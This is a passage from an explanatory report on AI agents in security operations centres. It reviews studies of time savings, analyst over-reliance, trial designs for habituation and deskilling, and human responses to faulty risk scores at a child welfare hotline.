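These figures suggest that A3 saved about half the time and that A2 saved anywhere from almost nothing to half. A5 may have saved or lost time, depending on how many of the tickets were complex. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the agent look slower than it was. But analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have picked the ones it handled well.

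All three analysts said afterwards that the agent had saved them time, and the 30% to 50% estimate is partly based on those statements. People can greatly overestimate how much time they save, as the novices did in the first Copilot trial.

The time saving across the whole SOC is smaller, because analysts used the agent on only some tickets. If all tickets take equally long, cutting the time spent on 48% of them by 30% to 50% reduces the total work by 14% to 24%. Use can be less consistent elsewhere. Ndichu and colleagues summarise a ten-month study of 45 SOC analysts with access to GPT-4, in which 41% of interactions were one-off conversations and only some of the analysts kept using it.

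### Microsoft's records from live operations

Microsoft has data from far more workplaces, but it did not randomly assign who used its AI. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) compared 89 adopters of generative AI with similar non-adopters. They used difference-in-differences, as some of the farm analysts did, so they credited the AI only with improvement beyond that of the non-adopters.

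The study found a 30% reduction in the time to resolve an incident, but only in the third month after adoption. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0487), and those for the first two months were not significant. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from almost no reduction to more than 50%. If the AI had no effect and the three monthly tests were independent, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

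Companies that adopted the AI may have made other changes at the same time, and matching them with similar companies removes only the differences recorded in the data. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded differences prevent a causal conclusion. Incidents also take less time to resolve if analysts stop checking the AI's work, so a shorter time is not necessarily an improvement.

The next study, by Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, covered four other outcomes and has the same weakness.

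| Outcome | Change with AI | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per security incident | −23% | |
| Chance that an incident is reopened | −68% | −19% and not significant without filtering the data |
| Time to classify a data-loss alert | −18% | Only real data losses, handled in the web portal |
| Time to resolve a conflict between device policies | −54% | |

Reopened incidents are the closest measure of accuracy, since analysts presumably reopen a case when they find they closed it too soon. But when analysts miss an attack, the incident stays closed until someone notices. If people and AI make the same mistakes, fewer incidents will be reopened and more attacks will succeed.

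A randomised trial offers a rough comparison for the last row. Bono and Xu found that Copilot saved IT administrators 22% of their time on device policy tasks, compared with the 54% in live operations. The difference may come from the kind of company that adopts AI, or from how time was measured. The trial timed people while they worked on a task, but the time to resolve a real conflict can include days when nobody is working on it.

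### What SOC staff say about their own checking

None of these records show whether analysts read what they approve. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations about their use of language models. Participants rated over-reliance the highest of five risks, above invented information and data leaks.

A few participants admitted they did not always check a model's output. Participants attributed this to time pressure, exhaustion, growing trust and explanations that sound right even when they are wrong. Some also thought that people feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI. One manager of a security operations centre predicted that staff would skip one review, then another, until "the LLM makes more and more decisions" without anyone noticing.

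Thurner and colleagues separate what participants had experienced from what they expected. Participants had experienced the unverified outputs, but the manager's account was a prediction, as was another participant's warning that analysts would lose their skills. The interviewers had included over-reliance in their list of risks, which may have made it seem more important. But people talking to a researcher about their job have reason to exaggerate how carefully they check, so the few who admitted to skipping checks are probably not the only ones who did.

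Most participants wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. Such a model would clear fewer attacks by mistake. But analysts who spend months dismissing false alarms may start to dismiss real attacks, and a one-hour trial is too short to detect this.

### How earlier cases change later ones

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 (19%) examined how its effect changes with repeated use or whether it persists after people lose access. The median number of decisions per person was 28, close to the 25 in Bono's trial. Wang and Baiocchi propose that trials measure four effects at each point in time. The example below uses invented figures for the share of attacks that analysts catch.

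| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | AI on every case so far, compared with never having AI | 84% − 80% = +4 points |
| Immediate | AI for the first time, compared with never having AI | 88% − 80% = +8 points |
| Habituation | AI on every case so far, compared with AI for the first time | 84% − 88% = −4 points |
| Skilling | AI withdrawn after regular use, compared with never having AI | 74% − 80% = −6 points |

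The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, a one-session trial would find a gain of about 8 points, twice what regular users get. It would also not show that regular users do worse than before whenever the AI is offline.

A crossover trial, in which everyone works for one period with AI and one without, can misstate the benefit of AI if using it changes how well people later work without it. Suppose half the analysts start with AI and half without. Both halves catch 84% of attacks while they have AI. Without it, those who have not used it yet catch 80%, but those who have just stopped using it catch only 74% because they have lost some skill. The average without AI is then 77%, so the AI seems to add 7 points instead of 4. A greater loss of skill would inflate the apparent benefit further, while learning from the AI would make the trial understate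 it. A break between the periods, like the four weeks in the Chinese pathology trial, gives temporary habits time to fade but may not restore a lost skill.

Randomising case by case causes a different problem, because people who see AI advice on half their cases get less used to it than people who see it on all of them. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the AI more often the more they have used it. Suppose full use eventually raises agreement by 20 points and half use by 10. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the extra 10 points of agreement from full use would raise accuracy by 8 points, so the trial understates the AI's long-run benefit. It also understates by 10 points how often regular users will follow the AI when it is wrong.

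An alternative trial design, the "stepped double wedge", randomly assigns some people to have AI throughout and some never to have it. Others start using it at different times, and the rest stop at different times. Comparing long-term users with people who have just started gives the habituation effect, and comparing people who have just stopped with those who never had AI gives the skilling effect.

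The design needs many people, because each comparison uses only some of them. In simulations of the same model, it needed at least 175 participants to estimate the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when full use raised agreement by 20 points, and about 3,700 when full use raised it by 5. Few SOCs have that many analysts. Colleagues also influence each other, so a company might have to randomise whole teams. The method assumes that the AI stays the same throughout the trial, but the university's agent changed several times in four months.

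A negative habituation effect could mean that people have come to trust the AI too much or that they have started to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. Seeding the agent's verdicts with known errors would also help. If analysts are becoming over-reliant, they will do better over time on cases where the agent is right and worse on those where it is wrong. If they are learning to ignore it, the reverse will happen.

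### Skill once the AI is gone

*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial that comes close to measuring a skilling effect in 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom could not code. Half had ChatGPT and training in how to use it. The other half learned to use Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, according to an earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*. Each consultant then had 90 minutes for each of two data science tasks.

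Wiles and colleagues found that consultants with ChatGPT outscored those without it by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Both groups then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the study found no evidence that the group that had used it did better.

Most of the consultants had little coding skill to lose, so this does not show that AI erodes skills people already have. It is more relevant to beginners, such as the student analysts at the university SOC, who train by working on tickets. An agent that gathers the evidence for them may leave them less able to do it themselves. Three hours of practice is also short, and the control group may have learned little too.

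The consultants did not learn when to distrust ChatGPT either. After the tasks, those who had used it were worse than the control group at predicting which problems it could solve.

There is less evidence about experienced staff. Wang and Baiocchi cite an observational study that raised concern that doctors who perform colonoscopies may lose skill after exposure to AI, but they consider the evidence on deskilling still early.

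### A hotline that displayed wrong scores

Researchers can hardly plant dangerous errors in live work, but real systems sometimes fail on their own. An American child maltreatment hotline used a tool that scored the risk in each report, and staff decided which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines whether staff noticed.

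Staff followed the tool less often when its score was wrong than when it was right, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. These were trained people making real decisions, and nobody had told them they were part of a test. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they used their experience and information from outside the tool when they decided to investigate some reports despite low scores.

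That outside information may be why the hotline staff did better than many of the people in the trials. Phishing analysts have less of it, because they mostly see the same evidence as the agent. The hotline's tool also gave only a score, without persuasive written reasons. The study compares wrong scores with right ones, so it can't show whether staff would have decided the wrongly scored cases even better with no score.

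Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If security analysts do the same, an agent's mistakes will mislead them most when it reports high confidence, so a team that checks a sample of closed cases should include plenty of high-confidence ones.
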